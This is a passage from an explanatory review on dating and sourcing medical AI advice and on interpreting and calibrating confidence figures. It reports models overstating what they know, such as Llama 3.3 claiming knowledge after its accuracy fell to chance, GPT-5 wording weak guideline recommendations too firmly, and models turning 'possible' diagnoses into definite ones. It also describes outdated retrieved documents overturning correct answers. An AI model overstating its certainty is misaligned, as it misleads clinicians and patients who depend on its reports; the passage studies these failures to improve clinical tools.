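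### Asking the model for the date

A model could instead supply the date itself, but the table suggests that this is unreliable even for the model's own cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which is nearly three years too early. That is OpenAI's published cutoff for GPT-3.5, so GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date from text by or about GPT-3.5. Grok 4 was off by about a year.

Qian and colleagues also asked about individual facts. Each option paired a possible value with a statement such as "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right on a plain test, where guessing would have given about 27%, but it chose an "I know" option for only 38%. Its statements were still informative, since it was 95% accurate on the facts it marked as known and 61% accurate on the rest. Llama 3.3 instead overstated its knowledge and kept choosing "I know" for seven quarters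 after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

The wording of a prompt could change these statements with little effect on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to predict each value as if it were the month before, the share of answers marked as already known fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. A model's statement about what it knew on a given date can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right. These results concern economic figures, and the "I know" statements may be more or less reliable for medical advice.

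The nearest medical equivalent is another part of TempoMed-Bench, in which Guan and colleagues used guidelines with exactly two editions. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked models whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one, according to the latest guideline at that time. The correct pattern was to switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year the advice changed. GPT-5 did so in 3.64% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.82%, and the three smaller models in none. GPT-5's answers followed no coherent pattern in 78.18% of cases. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, agreed with both recommendations for every year in more than half of cases.

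The test is very strict, because a model has to give 54 consistent answers for each change and a single inconsistent one is enough to fail. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 55 changes, in which case GPT-5 got two right. The researchers expected a "yes" to the old recommendation in every year before the update, including years before the older edition existed. A fairer scoring rule would raise the scores, but probably not enough to make the dates usable, because most of GPT-5's answers switched back and forth between neighbouring years.

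Other medical researchers have checked whether chatbots volunteer a date. In *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, Shah, Wells-Gatnik and colleagues (2026) put 25 questions about intermittent fasting and kidney disease to ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They scored the answers with DISCERN, a standard 16-item questionnaire for judging health information. Both chatbots scored lowest on whether it was clear when the information was produced, with 2.9 and 3.0 out of 5. Ordinary websites may be no better. *Quality and readability of online patient education materials for trigeminal Neuralgia*, a review of 22 web pages about a facial pain disorder, found an average score of 2.59 for dating the information. *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity* left out the items on sources and dates because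 chatbots don't routinely provide references.

There seems to be no published test that asks a medical model for the date and source of advice it has just given and then checks the reply. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) comes close, since some of its questions call for a recommendation "according to current clinical guidance" without supplying any documents, but the model doesn't have to say which guidance it used. The chains of editions behind TempoMed-Bench would make such a test fairly easy to build. Researchers could ask a model for a recommendation and the edition it came from, then check whether that edition contains it. The error to look for would be old advice with a recent date. This is probably common when a model dates its advice from memory, since GPT-5 so rarely placed a change in the right year.

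## How a system can date each claim from its sources

A system can take the date from a document instead of asking the model for it. Retrieval already supplies documents with the question, and ordinary software can read their dates. The model then writes only the advice, and the software adds the label.

Many clinical answer tools attach citations, but *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these usually lead to a whole web page, paper or guideline section, which leaves a busy clinician to find the relevant sentence. UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, has long printed two useful dates at the top of its articles: the date through which it has reviewed the literature and the date the article last changed. But both dates apply to the whole article, which may contain dozens of recommendations of different ages.

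### Six steps for one patient

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. US guidance used to recommend medication for patients like him only if the risk was at least 10%. A 2025 guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered the threshold to 7.5% and switched to a new risk calculator, PREVENT. He would have changed his diet and exercise first under the old rule, but he should now start medication as well.

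Suppose a model gives this answer on 1 December 2026:

> His ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 8.4%. At this level of risk, he should start blood pressure medication as well as changing his diet and exercise. He will probably need a second drug within a year.

A system could date it as follows:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** Here each sentence makes one main claim.
2. **Match each claim to a retrieved passage.** The advice on medication matches a passage in the 2025 guideline. The risk figure comes from the calculator and the patient's record. Nothing in the retrieved documents mentions a second drug within a year.
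3. **Read the source's dates.** The software copies these from the document, or from machine-readable fields if the publisher supplies them.
4. **Check a register for a later version.** The register is a list of which recommendations have replaced which, and which have lost their validity without a replacement.
5. **Print the label.** The software fills in a fixed template, so the model has no chance to invent a date.
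6. **Mark any claim without a source as undated.**

The doctor would then see this:

> His ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 8.4% *(PREVENT calculator; blood pressure measured 24 November 2026)*. At this level of risk, he should start blood pressure medication as well as changing his diet and exercise *(AHA/ACC high blood pressure guideline, August 2025; no later version found on 1 December 2026)*. He will probably need a second drug within a year *(undated because no source was found)*.

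The answer, the measurement and the check are invented. The fourth step might be the hardest. Zhang and colleagues' document library also contains a 2019 American guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease, which uses the 10% threshold. A model that relied on it could tell the man he doesn't need medication yet, and support this with an accurate quotation. A register that only tracked editions might miss the change, because it came in a guideline with a different title. A register therefore has to link individual recommendations as well as documents.

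### Splitting and matching

Zhang and colleagues tested the first two steps on 14 models. They used a model to generate 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received the same retrieved sections and was told to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked whether the quotations appeared in the guidelines. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether they supported everything in the claim, and its judgments agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

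| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the shortfall came from sentences that added a detail the quotation didn't contain. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about low-dose aspirin, starting at 12 weeks. Its quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. A date attached to that sentence would appear to cover the starting time as well. A system should therefore split such sentences further, in this case into separate claims about the dose, the purpose and the starting time. Long sentences failed more often, so shorter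 ones would also help, but they wouldn't solve the problem. Both larger Claude models did worse than GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length.

The last column shows the results after DeepSeek searched the same guideline sections for the missing details. It found support for most of the incomplete claims, so the models had often used the right material but quoted too little of it. This is a good reason to do the matching in a separate pass after the model has written its answer. If a system marked every claim without full support as undated, 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims would carry the mark, and readers would probably learn to ignore it. The further search would reduce that to 15%.

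An incomplete quotation does little harm to dating if the missing detail comes from the same edition, because the date is the same. It does more harm if half the sentence comes from a 2019 document and half from a 2025 one, in which case the label should show both dates.

Real questions would probably produce lower scores, since the researchers took the test questions from guidelines that the system held. The test also measured only whether the source supported the claim. Zhang and colleagues note that a fully supported claim can still be wrong because its source is outdated.

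### Working out whether a source still applies

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether four models could work out from dates alone if a source still applied. They used 50 changes in guidance or rules for which official sources gave a clear end date. For each change, they showed the models the same old document twice, once with a question date before the change and once with a date after it. The models should have followed the document the first time and rejected it the second.

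Given only the dates, the models adjusted their answers very little. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47, or in all 50 when the information was in a small table. The two smaller models improved less. Ordinary software can easily compare two dates, so the system should do this and give the model the result.

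Removing superseded passages before the model sees them is safer still, unless the question is about past practice. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly without any documents and added one outdated document, which made a Llama model wrong on 30% of the questions and a Qwen model wrong on 37%. When the models were instructed to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Some of that rise is just the models following the instruction, but developers of clinical tools often give similar instructions to stop models from making things up. An outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a strong model. The documents in these tests were only a line or two long, with a year and a recommended approach. A full guideline might contain more clues to the guideline's age, or make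 them harder to find.

Ordinary retrieval does little to keep out old versions of a recommendation. It usually ranks passages by how similar they are in meaning to the question, and two versions may differ by a single number. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions are almost equally similar to the question. It also cites VersionRAG, a retrieval system that tracks versions and answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Those questions weren't specifically about medical guidelines.

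A simpler remedy is to rank newer documents higher. When Ahmed and colleagues did this with accurate dates, outdated documents misled the models 4.6 to 10 percentage points less often. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking. Even with perfect dates, the newest document isn't always the right one, since a commentary or another country's guideline can be newer than the advice that applies.

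#### Building the register

The chains of guideline editions that Guan and colleagues built for TempoMed-Bench could be the start of a register. But a language model made the links from the earlier guidelines that each document cites, so they need checking. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* reused these chains and had GPT-5 sort the links into categories such as direct revisions, probable revisions, summaries, companion papers and guidelines that were merely related. It kept a link only if there was positive evidence, beyond a citation, that the later document updated or replaced the earlier one. After a further search for missing links, the set contained 1,266.

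The main set leaves out probable revisions, which makes sense for a test, where a false link would produce a bad question. In a clinical register, missing a replacement is worse than adding a false link. If the register misses a replacement, the doctor sees "no later version found" beside superseded advice, whereas a false link only sends the doctor to check a document unnecessarily. A clinical register should therefore keep the probable revisions and mark the older advice with something like "possibly superseded".

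Keeping the register current is also difficult in practice. Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive the official web pages for their 87 medical changes automatically, but 48 of the pages either blocked the software or were unavailable. When a check fails, the label should give the date of the last successful one. Some publishers make checking easier. NICE, for example, provides its guidelines through an interface designed for software, which *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) used.

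A reference work's update date doesn't reliably show whether its advice is new or current. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work similar to UpToDate, from December 2025 and September 2026. The publisher had revised 283 of the US articles, but only 140 contained a substantive clinical change, so the date often changed when the advice had not. Articles can also lag behind new guidelines. The December edition apparently still gave the 10% threshold for blood pressure medication about four months after the new guideline came out. A system that relies on such an article should also check the guideline behind it.

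#### How the errors add up

A label is right only if the match, the date and the status are all right. If the steps fail independently, the probability of a correct label is:

P(correct label) = P(correct match) × P(correct date) × P(correct status)

If the match is 93% accurate, roughly GPT-5.4's score after the further search, and the date and status are 98% and 95% accurate (both invented figures), the product is about 87%. If errors were independent across claims, an answer with eight claims would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.87⁸) of containing at least one faulty label. In practice the errors would cluster because claims in one answer often share a source, so many answers would be entirely right and a few wrong throughout. A developer needs to measure the accuracy of the finished labels, because it can be poor even when each step scores well.

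### A correct date on partly outdated advice

Even if every label is correct, the model still has to use the new guidance properly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* introduced a test of this called ChronoEvo, which covers 1,709 changes in recommendations. For each change, a model received the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the updated guideline, with the years of both, and had to update the advice. GPT-5 then judged whether the reply reflected the direction of the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the change.

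| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the 14 models, but it failed to fully incorporate 22% of the changes. In the blood pressure case, a model might follow the 2025 guideline in recommending medication from a risk of 7.5%, but tell the doctor to calculate the risk with the old equations. The label would correctly name the 2025 guideline, but half of the advice would predate it. Using the old equations would make no difference for the man in the example, whose risk is 8.1% on the old calculator and 8.4% on the new one. It would change the treatment for a patient whose two results fall on either side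 of 7.5%.

Most of the incomplete answers didn't contain old advice, though the researchers analysed the errors in detail only for Qwen3-4B, a small model. Of its answers, 41.5% were incomplete, while 5.9% kept clinically meaningful outdated content and 4.5% mixed incompatible old and new elements. Other common faults were a missing condition and the wrong strength of recommendation, which can still be serious. Two physicians reviewed 300 answers, a sample that deliberately included extra cases of some kinds of change, and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect.

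Answers kept outdated content most often when the new guideline adjusted a recommendation without changing its general direction. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6% where the advice had been extended to more patients, and 9.2% where it had been restricted to fewer, compared with 3.0% where the recommendation was entirely new. After adjustment for differences such as text length, changes to procedures also carried a higher risk than new recommendations.

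Replacements had the lowest rate of full incorporation. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% for recommendations that the new guideline had removed without replacing. There were only 73 replacements and 75 removals, and the differences across all 12 types of change could be due to chance, so the ranking is tentative.

An instruction to prioritize the new evidence helped a little. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers, and mixtures of old and new content fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the new evidence barely changed, rising from 58.5% to 59.3%.

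The test may exaggerate how much old content would persist in a well-designed system, because every prompt contained the old recommendation. Filtering out superseded passages would remove that source of error, though the model could still draw on old advice from its training. GPT-5 also extracted the changes, verified them and graded the answers, but it was slightly more generous than the physicians, judging 57.3% of their sample complete compared with their 52.0%.

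The matching step could catch some of these errors if it ran on the finished answer. A strict check would find that no passage in the 2025 guideline supports using the old calculator. The check would be worse at catching omissions, since a sentence can be true and still leave out a new restriction stated elsewhere in the guideline. To find these, the system would need to compare the answer with the whole recommendation and look for conditions that the model dropped.

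### Web search compared with the guidance itself

All of this depends on the system finding the right document. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, measured how much that matters. From the 140 articles with substantive changes, they generated 630 patient scenarios in which the updated advice differed from the old. They ran seven Gemini models on these scenarios, and another Gemini model judged whether each resulting plan followed the updated advice.

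| What the model received | Average adherence to the updated advice |
|---|---|
| The patient's case only | 70.9% |
| The case and web search results | about 75.5% |
| The case and the updated article | about 85.9% |

Web search therefore gave less than a third of the improvement that supplying the article did (4.6 points against 15.0). The researchers ran one round of searches per case, which they suggest can miss recent revisions or return older sources. An agent that searched repeatedly might do better, although search tools made only a modest difference in Guan and colleagues' test too. When the researchers supplied the outdated article instead, every model did worse than it had with no help.

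The same contrast appeared in a small early test. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, gave GPT-4 five invented cases in April 2024, days after the World Health Organization published a new hepatitis B guideline. Each case depended on something the guideline had changed, such as the amount of virus in the blood at which treatment should begin, which had dropped from 20,000 to 2,000 units per millilitre. Seven physicians judged 51% of GPT-4's answers consistent with the new guideline when it answered without the document, and 91% when the document was attached.

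In the Google study, about one plan in seven still fell short of the updated advice even with the right document. Part of the reason may be that a full article contains too much text. On a separate set of 3,200 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance in 83.1% of cases unaided, 92.4% with the full article and 96.2% with only the relevant section. Short passages are also easier to date and match to claims, so the system that gives the best advice may also be the easiest to label.

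Finding the right article is harder when the diagnosis is unknown. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five articles from a list of 354 titles, it included the right one for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of questions about what might be causing a patient's symptoms. A label on an answer to the second kind of question could be accurate but refer to guidance on the wrong disease. Region also matters. Without documents, the models scored 11.1 points lower on cases that called for international guidance than on the matching US cases, and giving them the wrong region's edition sharply lowered their scores on both.

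These percentages are somewhat uncertain because Gemini models wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers. The grading model agreed with physicians on 89% of a sample of 200 AI plans, but the researchers didn't repeat that check on the scenarios about updated guidance.

### Updating the model itself

Developers can also train new guidance into a model so that it no longer depends on finding a document. Huang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B and current US cancer guidelines. They first had the model label each current recommendation as correct or incorrect. For each one labeled incorrect, they had it generate an alternative and describe how the two differed. They then turned these differences into training questions in four formats.

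The best format, which the researchers call "dense clinical contrast", showed several similar cases beside one shared list of possible answers, so the model had to learn which recommendation belonged to which patient. They tested the result on 1,992 questions about cancer staging (how far a cancer has spread) and on HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians' questions across medicine.

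| Method | Cancer staging accuracy | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Training with shared answer lists | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Plain retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Retrieval with a method called CARE | 60.0% | 0.195 |
| Knowledge editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Knowledge editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Knowledge editing is meant to change a model's answers on selected facts and leave everything else alone, but here it badly damaged general performance. Retrieval also lowered the general score, perhaps because cancer guidelines interfered with a small model's answers to questions on other subjects. Training avoided this drop in general performance and brought the model close to much larger ones that had not been updated, such as GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1%.

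The comparison is weaker evidence against retrieval than it looks, because it used a 4-billion-parameter model, which is much worse at using long documents than the models in most current products. Retraining also has a drawback, because cancer guidance changes often and a developer would have to retrain and retest the model after each revision, for every specialty. The rules behind about 60% of the staging questions had changed in at least three successive revisions. By the researchers' count, the US guideline for the most common type of lung cancer goes through four to six versions a year, and the one for liver cancer goes through one to three.

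Training also doesn't solve the dating problem. The updated model gives better answers, but its sentences aren't linked to the guideline editions behind them, so the system would still need to retrieve a document to print a date. A developer could use training to make the model less likely to fall back on old advice, and retrieval to supply the source for the label.

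## What a confidence figure refers to and when it is calibrated

A correctly dated answer can still be wrong, and a confidence figure should help a doctor judge how likely that is. But "90%" beside a medical answer might instead refer to the patient's chance of having a disease, or to a rating of the research behind the advice. Nobody can check whether the figure is accurate without knowing what it refers to.

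### Five meanings of one number

Sacituzumab govitecan, the bladder cancer drug that lost its US approval in November 2024, shows how far the meanings can diverge. Suppose that in early May 2024, before the confirmatory trial failed, a doctor asked a model whether European guidance supported the drug for a man whose cancer had spread and kept growing after platinum chemotherapy. The model correctly replied that the EAU guideline suggested considering it. At least five labels could go beside this answer:

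| Label | Question it answers | For this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient risk | How likely is the patient to have the condition or outcome? | 28% chance that the tumour shrinks or disappears |
| Answer confidence | How likely is the answer to be correct? | 95% |
| Repeatability | How likely is the model to give the same answer again? | 99% |
| Certainty of evidence | How far can doctors trust the research? | Low |
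| Strength of recommendation | How firmly does the guideline body advise it? | Weak |

The 28% is the response rate in the drug's early trial. The 95%, the 99% and the "low" rating are invented, though "low" would suit a small trial with no comparison group.

A doctor who saw only "95%" might take it as the chance that the drug would work, although more than 70% of the patients in the trial didn't respond. Seeing only "28%" might lead a doctor to reject a correct answer. Of the five, only the strength of recommendation concerns what to do.

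Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, propose that a treatment tool should report the probability that each available treatment is the best one for the patient, such as 60% for a particular regimen. This differs from the chance that the regimen will work, because the regimen most likely to be best may still help only a few patients. The figure is hard to check because a patient usually gets one regimen and nobody sees how the others would have turned out.

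### The probability of the next word

A language model automatically produces one kind of probability, because it calculates one for every possible next word before picking a word. If "Yes" has a probability of 33%, the model will begin its reply with "Yes" in about 33 of 100 runs, unless the developer has changed the sampling settings. For a one-word answer, this probability measures how repeatable the answer is, but readers may mistake it for the patient's risk.

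*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) was an early explanation of why a model's next-word probability should not be treated as a pre-test probability, which is the probability of a disease before the test results are in. The researchers turned the records of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two models whether each patient had sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. The models had to choose between "A. Yes" and "B. No", and the researchers used the probability of each option as the prediction.

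These predictions always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. They barely changed with the patient or the disease, even though physicians who reviewed the charts had found sepsis in 43% of the patients and heart failure in 11%. A conventional statistical model trained on the same records did better on all three diagnoses. The language models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But a language model still learns its next-word probabilities mainly from text, and most text doesn't record how many patients with a given set of blood results had sepsis.

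The same probabilities may be more useful as a measure of confidence in an answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found them a promising way to predict whether a model had answered a medical question correctly.

A model can also repeat a wrong figure consistently. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, asked GPT-4 to estimate one patient's probability of pneumonia before any test, and repeated the question 100 times. The median reply was 72%, and the middle half of the replies lay between 69% and 78%. The reference range was 25% to 42%. A doctor who asked twice to check the answer would probably have got two similar figures, both far too high. The 553 clinicians who estimated the same probability did no better, with a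 median of 80%.

### Weak recommendations in firm words

Many guideline bodies use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence and the strength of recommendations. Certainty has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. The World Health Organization's *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults* describes certainty as the panel's confidence that the estimated effects of a treatment are good enough to support a decision. Strength has two levels, strong and weak, and many panels call the weak level "conditional".

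A table in the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* (2026) distinguishes strong from conditional recommendations by how many informed people would follow them. All or almost all would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not, so the doctor needs to spend time finding out what the individual patient wants.

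*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises panels to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, except in special circumstances. An obvious candidate is a patient who may die without treatment. In practice, the ratings for strength and certainty often don't match. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,582 recommendations from 23 US medical societies, not all of which use GRADE. Of the 2,303 strong recommendations, 73% rested on evidence that the societies had rated as less than strong.

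That percentage overstates the mismatch because it includes the 34% of strong recommendations with moderate evidence, which GRADE accepts. It also includes the 40% with weak, very weak or unrated evidence. A doctor can't tell how good the evidence is from the label "strong recommendation" in a model's output.

A model can also misstate the strength of a recommendation while getting its content right. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (2026), Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues wrote a short patient case for each of the 59 statements in four European guidelines on bowel endoscopy. In December 2025 they asked GPT-5.2 for the most appropriate management of each case under current guidelines. Three experts judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.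 An answer failed on wording if, for example, it told the doctor that a patient "should" have a procedure that the guideline only weakly recommended.

| Statements | Content agreed with the guideline | Wording fitted the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendations | 40 of 44 | 38 of 44 |
| Weak recommendations | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 38 of 41 | 37 of 41 |
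| Low-quality evidence | 16 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

GPT-5 therefore reported weak recommendations about as accurately as strong ones but usually worded the weak ones too firmly. A doctor reading such an answer would have no reason to ask about the patient's preferences. The researchers use "calibration" to mean how well the wording matches the strength of the recommendation. This is different from statistical calibration, defined below, which they could not measure because no answer contained a percentage to compare with outcomes.

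The sample is small, with one answer per case, and the experts knew the ratings when they judged the wording. The wording counts add up to 43 by strength and 45 by quality, but the reported total is 44. None of these problems is likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 5 of 15 and 38 of 44.

When the researchers told GPT-5 to consider both ratings and adjust its wording, the number of well-worded answers rose from 44 to 56. The prompt didn't supply the ratings, so GPT-5 may have been able to identify weak recommendations but only shown this when asked. It may also have become more cautious throughout, which would have raised the score if the experts mainly penalised overstatement.

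Models do something similar to statements about patients. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents in which annotators had marked how certain each diagnosis was. Of the uncertain diagnoses the models kept when summarising or revising the documents, they presented about two in five as definite. "Possible pneumonia" in a doctor's note could become "pneumonia" in the summary that the next doctor reads. A percentage would be harder to lose than a word like "possible", provided it kept its label.

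### Uncertainty that more information could remove

Even when a label identifies 50% as the patient's risk, a doctor may not know why the figure isn't higher or lower. Statisticians distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which more information could reduce, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which it could not.

The woman with a suspected pulmonary embolism either has a clot or doesn't, and a scan would almost settle the question, so most of the uncertainty in her 12% estimate is reducible. The 57-year-old man has an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and no test can show today whether he will have a heart attack in 2034. A better test might reduce that uncertainty somewhat, so how much of it is reducible depends partly on what doctors can measure.

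Some reducible uncertainty comes from gaps in the record. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) cites a survey of 32 US primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations had missing clinical information. In other cases the record is complete but the model learned from too few similar patients. A blood test would help with the first problem, while the second calls for a different model or a specialist.

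Hekler and Buettner (2026) write in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that most clinical AI systems merge irreducible and reducible uncertainty into one score, although the two call for different actions. A doctor has to plan for both outcomes when the uncertainty is irreducible, but can gather more data, consult an expert or decline to rely on the system when it is reducible. Hekler and Buettner also warn that clinicians may mistake a gap in a model's training for a difficult case.

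A little algebra shows why one number can't separate them. Let θ be the risk that an ideal model would give from the same information. Nobody knows θ exactly, so the system prints its average over the plausible values, p. The total uncertainty about whether the patient has the condition, measured as a variance, then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

The first part cannot be reduced with the information in hand, and the second comes from not knowing θ. For example, two hypothetical patients might both have a printed risk of 50%. For the first, a very large study of similar patients found a risk of 50%, so θ is known and the split is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. For the second, two equally credible models give risks of 10% and 90%, so the split is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Both patients get the same label, although finding out which model was right would remove almost two-thirds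 of the uncertainty about the second patient.

Disagreements this large do occur. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues built 59,400 models that used the same six pieces of information to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was cancerous. They used 594 combinations of statistical method, measurement choices and hospital, with 100 random training samples for each, and applied every model to the same 100 patients.

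When only the random sample differed, a patient's estimates typically spanned 22 percentage points with 400 patients in the training data and 4 points with 10,000, leaving out the most extreme 5% of estimates. When the other choices varied too, the average span was 39 points even with 10,000 patients, and for one patient it was 99. Yet the models performed similarly well across the whole group. At the usual 10% threshold for recommending surgery, about 11% of models on average would have led to a different decision from the majority.

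Some of this spread comes from applying models trained in Rome or Malmö to patients in Leuven, but hospitals often buy models that were trained elsewhere. A conventional confidence interval would miss most of the spread because it covers only the effect of random sampling. A model can improve decisions on average without giving a dependable figure for each patient, so Barreñada and colleagues don't conclude that doctors should stop using such models. They do want doctors to consider the uncertainty when discussing treatment.

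### How to measure calibration

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives the usual formal definition of calibration. Let S be the figure that the system prints, and let Y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The system is calibrated if, for every figure r that it gives:

P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r

When a confidence figure is calibrated, the event it refers to occurs in 80% of the cases labelled 80%, whether that event is a patient having the condition or an answer being correct. Certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation have no such event to count, so nobody can calibrate them in this sense. If a developer printed "90%" to mean "strong recommendation", no data could confirm or refute the number.

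As Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out, calibration shows how many events will occur but not which ones. Two common measures treat that limitation differently. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the cases into groups with similar figures. In each group it takes the gap between the average figure and the share of events, and it then averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

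ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average figure in group k − share of events in group k|

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each figure (p) and the outcome (y, which is 1 or 0). Lower is better for both measures.

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It labels 50 answers 90%, of which 40 are correct, and 50 answers 60%, of which 30 are correct. The first group is right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10, and the second has no gap:

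ECE = (0.5 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.05

For the Brier score, a correct answer labelled 90% adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36:

Brier score = (40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.205

If the developer instead labels all 100 answers 70%, the ECE falls to 0 because 70 are correct. The Brier score rises slightly, to (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. The labels are now perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a doctor decide which answers to doubt. With the original labels, a doctor with time to check 50 answers could pick those labelled 60% and find 20 of the 30 errors. With 70% on everything, the doctor would have to choose at random and would find about 15.

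The usual measure of discrimination makes this loss visible. The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a useless one. The Brier score also registers the loss because it combines three terms, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out:

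Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate term

The calibration term is the average squared gap within the groups. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall rate, so it is larger when the labels separate good answers from bad ones. The base-rate term depends only on the overall rate and is 0.7 × 0.3 here.

| Labels | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score | AUROC |
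|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the developer lowers 90% to 80% and leaves 60% alone, which is the best outcome for these two groups. The Brier scores are all close together, although the labels differ a good deal in usefulness. Brier scores are also hard to compare between diseases. A model that gives every patient the average risk has a Brier score of 0.25 when half of them have the disease and about 0.01 when 1% do.

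Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the researcher groups the answers. If 35 of the 50 answers labelled 60% had been correct, the two groups would have been off by 10 points in opposite directions, giving an ECE of 0.10. With all 100 answers in one group, the average figure would have been 75%, 75 answers would have been correct, and the ECE would have been 0.

In the study by Gao and colleagues, a low ECE made the next-word figures from both language models look better than they were for sepsis. Their ECE was 0.07, slightly better than the conventional model's 0.09, yet their average AUROC across the three diagnoses was 0.50, no better than chance. The figures stayed at about 33%, which happened to be fairly close to the 43% of patients who had sepsis. For heart failure, which only 11% had, the ECE was 0.21 for one language model and 0.25 for the other.

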